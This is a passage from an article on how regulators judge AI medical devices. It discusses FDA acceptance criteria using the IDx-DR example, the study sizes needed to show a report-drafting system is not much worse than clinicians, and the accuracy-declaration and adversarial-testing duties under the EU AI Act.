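Before the paper appeared, AdvaMed, which represents device makers, had argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review procedures, RAPS reported. AdvaMed had also opposed a single set of monitoring requirements for all AI devices and warned that duplicate rules could harm safety and innovation, according to Healthcare Dive. This opposition makes the proposed trade harder to negotiate, since the trade depends on monitoring strict enough to make up for weaker evidence before release.

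The digital health publication DHInsights also discusses the more basic question of what performance would be good enough. The FDA would have manufacturers set acceptance criteria in advance, but its discussion paper is not meant to specify what evidence the agency will expect. The criteria for IDx-DR were two percentages. For a system that drafts reports, someone would first have to define a serious error, choose the clinicians to compare the system with, and decide how much worse than those clinicians it may perform.

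That last decision also determines how large the study must be. Suppose clinicians and the drafter both make a significant error in 40% of reports. To have an 80% chance of showing that the drafter is less than ten percentage points worse, at the error level used in the IDx-DR trial, researchers would need about 380 reports from each. For a margin of five points, they would need about 1,500 from each. Researchers would still learn little about a rare but fatal error, which might not occur once in 1,500 reports.

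The FDA acknowledges that studies of open-ended outputs may not fit the usual statistical designs, and it asked for advice on sample sizes. The pass marks for IDx-DR were also partly a matter of judgement. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute them to regulatory requirements and expected enrolment, and don't calculate how many missed cases would be acceptable. But once the FDA and the researchers had agreed on the pass marks, anyone could check whether the device had met them.

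### Declared accuracy and adversarial testing in the EU

The EU's AI Act also sets different testing duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to state in the instructions for use what that level is and how they measured it. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body.

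Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, up-to-date methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce those risks. Neither article sets a numerical pass mark.

The manufacturer of the yes/no software could meet the duty to declare accuracy by reporting sensitivity and specificity and describing the test. The manufacturer of a report drafter that counts as a high-risk device would have the same duty, but would have to choose what "accuracy" means for a page of text. If the drafter uses a model with systemic risk, Article 55 applies to that model's developer, but adversarial tests for large-scale dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, would not measure how often the drafter reports a collapsed lung on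 the wrong side.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.
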